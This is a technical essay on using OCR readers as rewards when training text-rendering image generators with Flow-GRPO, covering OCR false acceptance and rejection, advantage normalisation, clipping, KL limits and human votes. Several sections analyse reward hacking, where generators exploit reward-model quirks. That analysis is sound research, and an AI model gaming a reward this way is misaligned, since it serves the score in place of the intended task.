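An OCR reader can accept malformed letters (false acceptance) and give low scores to legible ones (false rejection). Both errors follow fairly directly from how the software works.

### From picture to string

*PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PP-OCRv5, the chain of small neural networks inside version 3 of PaddleOCR. The older version in the original Flow-GRPO set-up follows the same main steps of finding the text, cutting it out and recognising the characters.

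Two optional networks can process the whole picture before recognition starts. One detects a page that lies on its side or upside down, and the other flattens a warped page, such as a photograph of a curled receipt. Flattening may straighten a wavy line of text, so that the waviness brings no penalty. Both networks are off in the sample run on PaddlePaddle's model card *pp ocrv5 server rec*.

The detector gives every pixel a probability of belonging to text. By default, according to PaddlePaddle's *General OCR Pipeline Usage Tutorial*, a pixel counts as text above 0.3, and a region is kept if its pixels average more than 0.6. The software ignores everything else, including any blurred or garbled word that scored too low. Detection can also fail on correctly written text, because faint or ornate letters may score too low and widely spaced letters may end up in separate regions.

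Next, the software cuts out the area between the four corners of each region and stretches it into a level rectangle. A line that runs uphill at 10 degrees is therefore level by the time it reaches the recogniser. The stretch doesn't straighten slanted letters, such as italics, or curved lines of text.

PaddleOCR lists regions roughly from top to bottom, and from left to right within a row, so it can put the words of slanted text in the wrong order. If "we meet never" climbs to the right and the detector treats each word as its own region, the last word sits highest and comes first, and the scorer receives "nevermeetwe". Turning that into the 11-character target takes 8 edits, so the reward is 0.27 even though the software recognised every letter. This kind of error, or letters that lean within a level crop, could explain the score of 0.50 for legible slanted text in the GDRO example.

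The recogniser receives each crop at a fixed height, 48 pixels in recent versions, which is less than a tenth of the height of a 512-pixel-high picture. Enlarging shorter letters to this height adds no detail, and shrinking taller ones can erase small breaks in their strokes.

PP-OCRv5 recognises characters using connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each narrow position across the crop, the network outputs a probability for each character it knows and for a blank. The decoder takes the most probable option at each position, merges neighbouring repeats and removes the blanks. For example, with a dash for the blank, "s s – a – l l e" becomes "sale".

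The OCR network has no output that means "an m with a leg missing", so it has to divide its probability among m, the other characters and the blank. If m is still the most probable, the network outputs the same string as it would for a perfect m.

PaddleOCR scores its confidence in each string by averaging the probabilities of the chosen characters. A defect may lower this score, but the score measures how clearly a character can be distinguished from others, so an ugly letter can still score high if it is unambiguous. The default cut-off is 0.0, which keeps every string.

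### Malformed letters that get full marks

OCR software is designed to tolerate badly formed letters. Cui and colleagues trained the PP-OCRv5 detector on rotated, blurred and distorted text. For the recogniser, they collected handwriting samples and labelled them with a large vision-language model. Examples like these train the network to give the same answer for many different shapes. The team report 26% fewer errors on non-standard handwriting than with earlier versions, and they list exam grading, bills and contracts among the uses. A better OCR reader may therefore accept more badly formed letters when it is used as a reward.

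Zhu and colleagues make a related point about hidden text. When an object covers part of a word, the reader is trained to return the whole word, and that training doesn't check whether the visible strokes are correctly formed.

In *GlyphPrinter*, Shuai, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an OCR model and a vision-language model pictures of correctly drawn text and pictures of the same text with faulty glyphs. Each model gave the same reading for both versions, so an OCR reward would have scored the faulty pictures as highly as the correct ones. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that the kinds of reader used in training can accept faulty glyphs, but not how often they do.

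Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test, in which each reader had to find the malformed characters that human annotators had marked in generated pictures. A reader's count was acceptable if it was between 70% and 143% of the annotators' count. The table gives the F1 score for whole pictures. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reader | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
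| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| GOT-OCR-2.0 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking version | 0.214 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after the team's training | 0.862 | 0.925 |

PP-OCRv5's score of zero was close to inevitable, because an ordinary OCR reader has no way to mark a character as malformed. It would score near zero even if it misread every malformed letter. The test therefore confirms that the output string carries no information about letter shape. It doesn't measure how often PaddleOCR returns the requested word when the letters are malformed, which matters most for the reward.

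The results for the general vision-language models are more informative, because Zhu and colleagues could ask these models directly to mark the bad characters. The models still missed most of them. They were leading models in 2025, and their successors may well do better. The last row shows that the same Qwen3-VL-8B did well after the team trained it on marked examples, so the difficulty isn't inherent in this kind of model.

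Zhu and colleagues describe a second failure, which they call invisibility, in which OCR readers often skip badly blurred or distorted text. They argue that this inflates the reward because the skipped text adds no edits. That is true of stray gibberish in the background, but if the reader skips a letter or word that the prompt asked for, the missing characters count as errors and the reward falls. Invisibility should therefore inflate the reward more when the garbled text is around a sign than when it is on the sign itself.

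### Readers that correct the spelling

Zhu and colleagues attribute false acceptance to the OCR readers' language priors. Several groups measured the effect of these priors in 2026, but mostly with well-formed letters that spell the wrong word.

*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a small vision-language model built for OCR, introduced one of the harshest tests, CHAOS-Bench. The benchmark's developers took pages from academic papers, changed one character in each of two or three words per page, and dropped any change that produced another dictionary word. A reader succeeds on an altered word only if it copies the misspelling exactly.

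Existing OCR readers rarely copied altered words correctly. Recall, the average share of these words copied correctly, was 3.0% for dots.ocr, 6.0% for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, 6.3% for DeepSeek-OCR 2 and 14.2% for HunyuanOCR-1.5. A later model, presented in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), scored 3.7 points higher than HunyuanOCR-1.5. *MonkeyOCRv2* found that part of the gain came from also training the visual encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, to reconstruct pictures. According to the paper, the encoder tends to learn "semantic shortcuts" without this training. If so, some of the visual evidence is lost before it reaches the language part of the model.

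A miss on CHAOS-Bench can be a correction or any other misreading. The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on two benchmarks. On CHAOS-Bench, the model copied 4.0% of the altered words. On GlitchText, which puts errors into familiar passages on a plain background, it identified 76% of the errors and corrected 15%.

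They then trained the model to copy what is on the page. For altered pages, the reward combined overall similarity to the true text with the share of altered words that the model reproduced exactly. The training compared groups of answers to the same page, as Flow-GRPO compares groups of pictures. This alone raised recall on CHAOS-Bench to 51.5%. The full method, GAD-RL, reached 59.9% by adding guidance from a second model that has the correct transcription, and weakening that guidance as the first model improves. The score for reading ordinary documents also rose, from 80.1 to 91.2. It therefore seems that training causes much of the rewriting and that different training can remove it, although the improved model still missed about two in five altered words.

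Image generators' output is more like signs and shopfronts than academic pages. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested 15 vision-language model configurations on scene text that differs from the conventional wording. The models returned the conventional word in 26% of cases on average, even though the print was clear, with rates from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 59% for InternVL3-38B. With moderate blur, the average rose from 15% to 28% for closed models and from 34% to 43% for open models. The pictures that Flow-GRPO scores are blurrier than finished ones, so a vision-language model used as the reader might correct more errors in them than it would in the final product.

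However, most OCR-reward experiments use PaddleOCR's ordinary pipeline as the reader, which is a different kind of system from the vision-language models above. (PaddleOCR-VL, despite its name, is a vision-language model.) Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* They printed documents with about 5% of the characters wrong and gave them to 15 systems. In one condition, they shuffled the inner letters of some English words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". The table shows how often a reader returned the original word instead of the scrambled one.

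| Reader | Kind | Scrambled words restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 0% |
| docTR | traditional OCR | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general vision-language model | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general vision-language model | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general vision-language model | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | vision-language model for OCR | 58.6% |

Lee and colleagues class PaddleOCR's ordinary pipeline as traditional OCR, like Tesseract, but they didn't test it. If it behaves like the two traditional systems they did test, it should rarely turn a misspelled word into a correct one. This weakens the language explanation for the standard OCR reward. Language could still have some influence, because the PP-OCRv5 recogniser is trained with guidance from a second network that models the character sequence, and this could pass on some knowledge of common spellings. But tolerance of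 odd shapes in individual characters is enough to explain why the recogniser reads a broken m as m.

Suppose the prompt asks for "diamond sale" and the generator draws "diamomd sale" in clean letters. PaddleOCR will probably return the misspelling, for a reward of 0.91. A vision-language model may return "diamond sale", for a reward of 1. Developers who replace PaddleOCR with such a model, as the verl-omni toolkit allows, may get a reader that reads unusual lettering more accurately but misses more spelling mistakes. The Gemini 3 Flash result suggests that this trade-off can be avoided.

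The risk is probably greatest for short words. Lee and colleagues examined one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which restored up to 10% of altered words with four to six letters and none with more than seven letters. The prompts used for OCR rewards are full of short words such as "sale", "next" and "exit".

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR on pages of random letters in word-length groups and on pages where some words had swapped or shuffled letters. Accuracy fell, and the study concludes that the model depends heavily on known words. This implies that a reward based on such a reader would also be lower for invented brand names, even when the generator had drawn them perfectly well.

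People fill in words too. Lee and colleagues compare the behaviour to the way readers recover the meaning of text with scrambled letters. A person who glances at "diamomd sale" may well miss the mistake, but someone judging the picture can look at the letters again.

### Legible text that gets low marks

The developers' own tests suggest which lettering is hard for PaddleOCR. PaddlePaddle's model card *PP OCRv5 server det onnx* lists the detector's scores, from 0 to 1, on different kinds of text.

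| Kind of text | Detection score |
| --- | --- |
| Printed English | 0.917 |
| Distorted text | 0.876 |
| Handwritten English | 0.841 |
| Rotated text | 0.800 |
| Artistic text | 0.673 |

Artistic lettering has the lowest score here by a wide margin, and many of the training prompts ask for it. The comparison is rough, since each row uses different pictures and some sets may be harder for other reasons. It also covers only the first main step, so it excludes mistakes in recognising the characters. The older reader in the original Flow-GRPO set-up was probably worse on difficult text. PaddlePaddle's *Introduction to PP-OCRv5* reports a 13-percentage-point improvement over the previous generation on an internal test set of complex scenes.

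The *TextPecker* experiments provide some evidence from generated pictures. Zhu and colleagues asked readers to find malformed characters and also measured how much of the well-formed text each reader recovered. PP-OCRv5, an ordinary OCR reader, had a recall of 0.72 for English and 0.92 for Chinese, so it missed over a quarter of the English text that annotators considered well formed. Qwen3-VL-8B's recall for English rose from 0.81 to 0.92 after the team trained it on such pictures. The figures don't separate slanted or decorative text from small text, so they don't show which features caused the misses.

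In *AIRRI*, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) had the opposite aim of making text that software can't read, to stop students from feeding screenshots of their assignments to a chatbot. They spaced out the letters and words, varied each letter's opacity, and laid faint stripes over the page. They ran three readers on the plain and altered versions and computed the character error rate, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the true text. They ignored capitalization and spaces, so an OCR reward on the same text would be roughly one minus this rate.

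| Reader | University assignments, plain → altered | School reading passages, plain → altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EasyOCR | 7% → 56% | 7% → 81% |
| Tesseract | 2% → 100% | 1% → 39% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 31% → 48% | 1% → 90% |

The reward based on EasyOCR's reading of the assignments would drop from about 0.93 to 0.44, even with every letter still in place. The readers also fail in different ways. Tesseract did worst on the assignments and best on the school passages, although the alterations were of the same kind. A generator trained against one reader would therefore learn to avoid that reader's weaknesses, which may differ from another reader's.

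The evidence that people could read the altered text is much weaker. Salaun and colleagues interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology, but didn't measure anyone's reading speed or accuracy. All four experts found vertical stripes readable, a 50% variation in opacity acceptable, and diagonal stripes unreadable. One said that diagonal stripes "break up the letterforms". The altered documents in the table had stripes at 25 degrees, so the large error rates may come from pages that people would also struggle to read.

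Separate tests of each alteration offer a little evidence about the disagreement. Stripes alone raised the character error rate by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for uneven opacity and 4 for added specks. Salaun and colleagues describe vertical stripes as the stripe design that was hardest for software to read and easiest for people, which is their best evidence of a real gap between the two. Uneven opacity is weaker evidence because it had little effect on the software until it was strong enough to bother people too.

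Other attacks search for pixel changes that make a reader fail. The strongest one tested, called ADBA, could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. It raised the error rate on the lines it altered to between 43% and 58%, depending on the reader and the documents. Smaller changes had little effect on EasyOCR and Tesseract.

None of these tests slants the letters, and none includes PaddleOCR. AIRRI supports the claim that a pattern or an unusual layout can make an OCR reader fail even when the letters are intact. The evidence for slant is the detector's lower score on rotated text and the single GDRO example.

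### What each error would do to the lettering

False acceptance is the error that would leave letters misshapen. If the OCR reader reads both a broken m and a well-formed one as m, the two images get the same score, so training doesn't favour the well-formed one. Defects from the base model can then survive, and new ones can appear as training changes other things. But false acceptance alone doesn't push the model towards worse letters. That requires a malformed version to outscore a better one, as when a crude upright word gets full marks and a graceful slanted one gets half. The reader has then made both errors, accepting the crude word and misreading part of the graceful one.

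False rejection would push the model towards large, upright text. The OCR reader gives different scores to two pictures that people read equally well, and training favours the plainer one. The detection scores suggest that this would affect decorative lettering most, followed by rotated text.

The explanation for large lettering is less complete. Small text is hard to recognise because it has little detail, so some enlargement should raise the score. But because the crops have a fixed height, the recogniser gains no extra detail once letters fill about a tenth of a 512-pixel picture. The giant lettering that GDRO describes must be partly due to something else, such as easier detection or the generator's difficulty drawing small letters.

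## How does training turn a scoring error into a habit?

A single wrong score for a slanted sign has almost no effect on an image generator, but Flow-GRPO uses 1,152 scores in every round. Over that many pictures, random errors mostly cancel out, while errors that consistently favour the same kind of lettering add up. How quickly they add up depends on how the training program turns scores into changes to the network.

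### Making the pictures differ

Ordinary flow-matching generation follows a fixed path from the starting noise, written dx_t = v_θ dt. Here v_θ is the velocity that the network predicts, and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. A fixed path gives the training program no probabilities to raise or lower, so Liu and colleagues add noise along the way:

dx_t = [v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ)] dt + σ_t dw

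The term dw is fresh random noise, and σ_t = a · √(t / (1 − t)) is its strength, with a = 0.7 in the released models. The extra term in the brackets offsets the noise, so in theory each stage has the same distribution of pictures as it would without the noise. At t = 0.9, when the picture is still mostly noise, the added noise is nine times as strong as at t = 0.1, so pictures from the same prompt can differ in layout as well as detail. According to the verl-omni toolkit's guide, more noise gives more variety but can hurt image quality.

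In practice the software makes a picture in ten separate steps, drawing each new version from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, μ_θ, and the noise schedule fixes its width. Zhang and Liu point out that the network therefore can't widen its search on a prompt where every picture fails. But it can narrow its search by learning to turn many different draws of noise into nearly the same picture.

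### From scores to advantages

The program next gives each picture an advantage, a number that sets the direction and size of that picture's effect on the network. For a group of G pictures with rewards r_1 to r_G, the published formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains four upright signs that score 1.0 and four slanted but legible ones that score 0.5, as in the example from Wang and colleagues. Now suppose instead that the slanted signs score 0.95, which is what one misread character costs on a 20-character sign.

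| Score of the slanted signs | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage, upright | Advantage, slanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.025 | +1 | −1 |

The second scoring error is a tenth the size of the first but has the same effect on the update. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage and attributes reward hacking in image generators to it.

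However, the released Flow-GRPO code doesn't follow the published formula. According to *CANDOR* (2026), it subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, plus 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and Liu list the same choice among the released settings for a different task, composing objects. If the standard deviation across the batch is 0.25, the first group still gets advantages of +1 and −1, but the second gets only +0.1 and −0.1. The table's second row therefore applies to the published method and other implementations that divide by the group's own standard deviation, but it overstates the effect of a small bias under the released code.

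*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also adopts the batch-wide version. It explains that removing the division would make the size of each update depend on the scale of the reward, which could make training unstable or very slow.

Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation gives less protection against small biases as training succeeds. Once 95% of the pictures in a batch score 1.0 and the rest score 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.11. The same gap of 0.05 then produces advantages of about +0.23 and −0.23, more than twice as large as before. Small biases should therefore matter more late in training, when most of the spelling is already right and the model has less left to learn.

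Both versions subtract the group mean, which removes any error that affects every picture from a prompt equally. If the OCR reader scores all 24 pictures 0.3 too low because the prompt asks for ornate gold script, the advantages don't change. A scoring error changes the advantages only if it differs between pictures in the group.

How strongly training reinforces a style also depends on how common the style is in the group. If one of eight signs is upright and advantages are divided by the spread of the group's scores, the upright sign gets an advantage of +2.6 and each slanted one gets −0.4. As upright signs become more common, the advantage for each one shrinks. When all eight are upright and score 1.0, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

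The bias has become a habit once no slanted pictures remain in the group. With none to compare, the reward pushes the model neither towards upright text nor away from it. If a slanted picture later turns up by chance, it will score lower, and training will again discourage slanted text. Only the KL penalty pushes the model back towards the base model's mix of styles.

### The clipped update

The program then adjusts the weights to make steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. For each step it computes the ratio

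ρ = p_θ(x_next | x_t, c) / p_old(x_next | x_t, c)

which compares the probability of that step under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated the picture. The letter c stands for the prompt. The quantity to maximise, averaged over pictures and steps, is

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_base)

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Raising ρ above the upper limit brings no further gain for a picture with a positive advantage, nor does lowering it below the lower limit for a picture with a negative one. Zhang and Liu give ε as 0.0001 in the released settings for the object task, so the limits are very tight.

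Clipping limits how much the model changes in each round but does little to limit the total change. Each round starts from the latest weights, so the probability ratio ρ resets to 1 and the model can move a little further in the same direction. A bias that persists over hundreds of rounds can therefore change the lettering substantially, even if no single update is large.

The clip also fails to restrain steps from high-scoring pictures properly, because their ratios reach the upper limit too rarely. In the notes to their code, Liu and colleagues report that the average ratio is consistently below 1, especially in the late, low-noise steps. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering, the training score kept rising while a separate measure of quality fell. Some of the damage from OCR training may therefore come from the update rule, and a better reader wouldn't remove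 that part. The team has released a modified method, GRPO-Guard, that corrects the ratios.

The KL penalty works differently because it always measures the distance from the base model. Both models draw each step from a bell curve of the same width s, so the penalty for one step is

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2s²)

The penalty grows as the model drifts, until it balances the push from the reward.

### Where the push would end

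If training could run to its ideal end point, with plain rewards and a KL penalty of weight β, theory gives the result exactly:

p*(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β)

The trained model would produce each picture with a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the base model writes upright text in 10% of its pictures for some prompt. If pictures with upright text score 1.0 and all others score 0.5, the odds of upright text rise by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. The odds were 1 to 9 and become about 16.5 to 1, which raises the share of upright text from 10% to about 94%.

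With a gap of 0.05, the factor is 1.65 and the share rises to about 15%. Without normalisation, a small bias therefore has a small effect even at the end of training. Normalising the rewards changes this, because dividing them by a standard deviation s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. If s stayed at 0.25, the gap of 0.05 would raise the share from 10% to about 45%. In real runs s changes from round to round, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular model will behave. For the same reason, the weight of 0.04 that Liu and colleagues used for text can't be used directly in the formula.

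Training reinforces a style roughly according to its average score. Large lettering can therefore be favored without beating small lettering in every picture, as long as the OCR reader misreads its characters somewhat less often. This seems likely because the training pictures are noisy.

The formula also predicts that two pictures with equal rewards keep their relative frequency. If half of the base model's perfectly read signs had modest lettering and half had enormous lettering, that split should remain after training. The giant text that Wang and colleagues saw therefore needs further explanation. Either very large letters still scored better on average than moderately large ones, or the style spread for reasons that the formula leaves out.

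### Does training select styles or create them?

Under the ideal formula, a picture that the base model never produces keeps a probability of zero, so training can only change the probabilities of pictures the model could already produce. Real networks are less constrained because every prompt uses the same weights, and training on one prompt can change the pictures for another.

Zhang and Liu tried to separate the two effects in November 2026. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the released Flow-GRPO text model on their 200 test prompts, with 32 pictures per prompt from each model. A picture succeeded if it got full marks from the OCR reader. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k pictures succeeds. If m of n pictures succeeded, the estimate is

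pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. If training only selects, single pictures should succeed more often while pass@32 barely moves. If it creates something new, pass@32 should rise too.

Training raised the share of exact text readings from 19% to 64%. The base model needs 12 tries to match one picture from the trained model, and 84% of the gain came on strings that the base model had already rendered at least once. But the trained model also rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the base model had missed in all 32 tries. For "Unlock Secrets", successes rose from 0 to 28 out of 32.

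| Length of string | Exact reading in one picture | At least one exact reading in 32 | Strings never rendered before training | Of those, rendered after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 13 characters | 0.28 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 12 | 9 |
| 14 to 16 | 0.16 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 1.00 | 12 | 12 |
| 17 or more | 0.10 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.97 | 18 | 16 |

"Never rendered" means that the base model failed in all 32 tries. Its true success rate on such a string could still be as high as 9%, so some of the rescued strings were rare, not impossible. Across all 42, the trained model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 93% for strings that the base model got right in more than half of its pictures. Strings that were easy before training were mostly still the easy ones afterward, as selection would produce.

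Partial credit probably helped with the rest, because it lets training improve a word letter by letter before any picture gets it completely right.

Neither model rendered "Masters Degree Awarded", "Mitochondria Powerhouse", "Sea Rover", "subsequently" or "E=mc²". Length doesn't explain this list, since "Sea Rover" is short. Some of these may be the OCR reader's failures. If it reads the superscript as an ordinary 2, even a perfect drawing of the equation won't get full marks. Zhang and Liu didn't have people check the pictures, so "rendered" throughout means that the OCR reader returned the right string.

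Zhang and Liu's results on object prompts show that this kind of training can also teach a model to produce arrangements it never produced before. The base model never satisfied 31 of the prompts that ask for one object beside, above or below another. Asked for a dog to the right of a tie, it mostly drew a dog wearing a tie. The model that Flow-GRPO had trained on object prompts got those 31 right 93% of the time. In Zhang and Liu's own smaller training runs, training first made arrangements that the base model could already produce more common. After 26,000 pictures, the gain was only what one or two extra draws per prompt would give, and arrangements that the base model had never produced became common only later. They didn't run the same experiment on text.

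Their explanation is that many prompts fail for a shared reason. To a first approximation, one update on prompt A changes the log-probability of a picture for prompt B by

η · ∇log p(picture | B) · ∇J(A)

where η is the learning rate, J(A) is the training objective for prompt A, and each ∇ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the quantity after it. When the two directions agree, training on A makes the picture for B more likely, even if the model has never succeeded on B.

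The same reasoning should apply to a bias in the score. If large, upright text scores higher on billboards, stickers and shop windows, all of those prompts push the weights in a similar direction. The trained model could then use that style for a prompt where the base model almost never did, such as the request for a map that produced a giant banner in Wang and colleagues' samples. This is an inference, because Zhang and Liu didn't measure whether the prompts push in similar directions. They also didn't sort the pictures by the size or slant of the lettering, so nobody has shown whether the base model already produced the giant text occasionally.

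The evidence of lost variety comes only from object prompts. The average difference between two pictures from the same prompt, measured with an image-recognition network, fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training. It fell almost as much among correct pictures alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the drop didn't come only from removing varied mistakes. Correct pictures had become more alike even though the reward scored them all equally.

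Instead of training the model, a developer could generate 12 pictures per prompt and keep the one that the OCR reader scores highest. This would carry over much of the same bias. If 10% of the pictures have upright text and these always outscore the rest, the best of 12 will have upright text about 72% of the time. But the model's weights don't change, so anyone who wants a slanted sign can switch the selection off.

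### Training on scores and training on gradients

Flow-GRPO treats the OCR reader as a black box that takes in a picture and returns a score. Other methods, including ReFL and DRaFT, need a differentiable reward, meaning the program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. They pass this information, the gradient, back through the generator and adjust its weights to raise the score.

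The gradient makes training efficient, but it can lead to pictures that exploit quirks of the reward model. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to an adversarial attack, in which tiny, meaningless changes to an image completely change a classifier's answer. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of DRaFT against a model of human preference, and tracked how sharply the reward dropped under small changes to the pictures:

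S = average of [r(x) − min r(x + δ)], with δ no larger than a set size

Sharper rewards correlated with lower scores from two other preference models (−0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and these scores were both measured during a single kind of training run, so the correlations may partly arise because both change over time. But training on a smoothed version of the reward reduced the hacking, which supports the explanation.

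Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compared the two families directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 against the preference model ImageReward and had people judge the results on 400 prompts. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.29, but came fourth of five methods with the human judges. Its pictures, like DRaFT's, were often over-detailed and full of fine-grained noise. The team's own method, which uses only the scores, came first with the judges and had an ImageReward score of 0.85.

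ReFL reached a much higher reward, so that comparison alone can't show whether the gradient or the higher score caused the damage. DRaFT is a better comparison because it reached nearly the same score as the team's method, 0.82, and people still ranked it lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct access to the gradient makes reward hacking more likely. But their method also kept the original training loss as a restraint, which may explain part of the difference.

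The standard OCR reward offers no useful gradient because it changes only in whole edits. Slightly changing one pixel usually leaves the score the same, until the OCR reader reads a character differently and the score jumps. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the OCR reward as non-differentiable and train on it with methods that need only scores. They found methods that use the reward's gradient the most effective for differentiable rewards.

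Score-only training can reinforce only what the noisy sampler happens to produce, and the sampler is far more likely to produce large or upright letters by chance than a precise pattern that fools the OCR reader. This makes hidden pixel patterns a less likely explanation for high OCR scores. Most reported changes are visible ones, like those to the letters. Stripes appeared in one of Wang and colleagues' runs, but as part of a general collapse in quality, and nothing indicates that they raised the score.

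The protection depends on the string comparison. If a developer instead rewarded the probability that PaddleOCR's recogniser gives to the target text and followed its gradient, the generator would probably train faster, but the gradient would also indicate which pixels to change to get a broken letter accepted.

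## Do people judge the results to be worse?

Four teams have asked people to compare pictures from generators trained against an OCR reward with other pictures, and people mostly preferred the others. But only two of the teams included the base model without this training, and they got opposite results on whether the training had made the text more accurate.

### Four things a voter might judge

A question about "text accuracy" or "quality" can cover several judgements:

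- **Spelling:** the right characters appear in the right order.
- **Legibility:** a person can read the words without effort.
- **Letter shape:** the strokes are complete and well formed.
- **The whole picture:** the scene is attractive and complete, it matches the prompt, and the text sits naturally in it.

A picture can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A picture with "Diamomd sale" in crisp capitals fails only on spelling. Perfectly written text can also spoil a picture, for example when "diamond sale" covers the entire shop window.

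People can rate legibility, match to the intended text, and overall quality separately when asked. In *TextPixs* (2025), 50 evaluators rated 500 pictures on each from 1 to 5. The system being tested, which was trained partly on OCR feedback, scored higher than the older TextDiffuser-2 on legibility (4.7 to 3.8) and text match (4.6 to 3.9), but almost the same on overall quality (4.5 to 4.4). The evaluators didn't see pictures from the same generator without the OCR feedback, so the ratings don't show what the feedback contributed.

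*UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of text rendering in English and Chinese, warns that a high human quality rating doesn't establish that every character is right. Confirming that requires a transcription check, and none of the four teams describes having its voters transcribe the text.

### FLUX.1: better text, worse pictures

Wang and colleagues, who developed GDRO, ran the most informative vote. They picked 20 sets of pictures at random from the OCR task and sent them to 21 people. Each set had four pictures: one from the untrained FLUX.1, one from the GDRO copy, and two from the Flow-GRPO copy, one made when its average OCR score was 0.87 and the other when it was 0.95. For each set, people picked a winner for text accuracy, match to the prompt, and general quality. They could declare a tie between the three trained versions.

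| Choice | Text accuracy | Match with the prompt | General quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1, untrained | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| GDRO, OCR score 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR score 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR score 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| Tie between the trained versions | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

If all 21 people voted on all 20 sets, each question received 420 votes. The percentages in the table are consistent with this, since each corresponds to a whole number of votes out of 420.

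The untrained model received only 8 of the 420 votes on text accuracy. In the rest, people either chose a trained version or called the trained versions equal. People therefore broadly agreed with the OCR reader that training had improved the text. The vote share probably overstates the improvement, because voters could not declare a four-way tie. Someone who saw four correctly spelled signs would most likely have chosen the tie between the trained versions.

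People mostly saw no difference in accuracy between the three trained versions, even though one had an OCR score of 0.95 and the other two scored 0.87. Wang and colleagues conclude that the real accuracies were almost the same. If they are right, little of the 0.08 difference came from better spelling, and much of it came from text that was easier for the software to read.

I trust that conclusion less than the first one. A gap of 0.08 could come from 16% of the pictures scoring 0.5 instead of 1.0, which is about three pictures in a sample of 20. The voting options could also hide an error, because none of them fitted a case where two trained versions spelled a sign correctly and the third didn't. Some voters may have chosen the tie instead.

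On overall picture quality, however, the untrained model won 139 votes, even though it often misspelled the text. The Flow-GRPO copy at 0.87 won 75, and the copy at 0.95 won 34. Votes fell as training against the OCR reader increased, which fits the giant text and lost detail that Wang and colleagues describe.

The two Flow-GRPO entries may have taken votes from each other. On general quality this doesn't change the order: even if every vote for the copy at 0.87 had gone to the copy at 0.95, it would have had 109, still fewer than the untrained model's 139. On the match with the prompt, the same exercise gives 111 votes against 112. The evidence that people found the OCR-trained pictures less faithful to the prompt than the untrained ones is therefore weaker than the gap between 9.52% and 26.67% suggests. (The untrained model and GDRO may have split votes too, since their pictures often look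 alike.)

### Qwen-Image: fewer votes even for the text

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, got a worse result for the OCR reward. They used Qwen-Image-2512, a generator that already spells well. Ten people saw pictures from four versions of it, in shuffled order and without knowing which version made which. They picked the best picture for text accuracy (correct and legible text) and for text aesthetics (the visual quality and naturalness of the text).

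| Version of Qwen-Image-2512 | Text accuracy | Text aesthetics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 21.30% | 24.80% |
| Flow-GRPO with an OCR reward | 9.40% | 13.10% |
| Flow-GRPO with the TextPecker reward | 22.50% | 22.70% |
| The team's own reward and training method | 46.80% | 39.40% |

The OCR-trained version came last on both questions, and the untrained model won about twice as many votes.

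One likely reason for the difference from the FLUX.1 vote is that Qwen-Image had much less room to improve. Before OCR training, FLUX.1 made many obvious mistakes that training could correct. In Hu and colleagues' automated tests, OCR training raised FLUX.1-dev's share of correct words on the CVTG-2k benchmark from 0.503 to 0.686. For Qwen-Image-2512, the share fell slightly, from 0.844 to 0.832. Its score for long English passages also fell, from 0.952 to 0.947, although some other text scores improved. The ten voters judged only the Qwen-Image pictures.

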